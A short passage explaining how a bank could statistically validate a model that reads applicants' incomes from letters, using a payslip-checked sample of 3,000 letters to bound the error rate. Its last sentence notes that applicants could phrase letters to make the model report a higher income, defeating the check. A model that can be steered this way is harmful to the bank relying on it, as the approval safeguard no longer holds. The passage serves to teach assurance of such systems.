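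The requirement that nobody earning less than 3,000 euros gets an automatic approval does depend on the model. To support it, the bank could take a random sample of letters and compare the incomes the model read with the applicants' payslips. If the model read the income correctly in all of 3,000 letters, the bank could be 95 percent confident that the model misreads fewer than about 0.1 percent of similar letters. That figure would no longer apply once applicants learned to phrase their letters so that the model reports a higher income.
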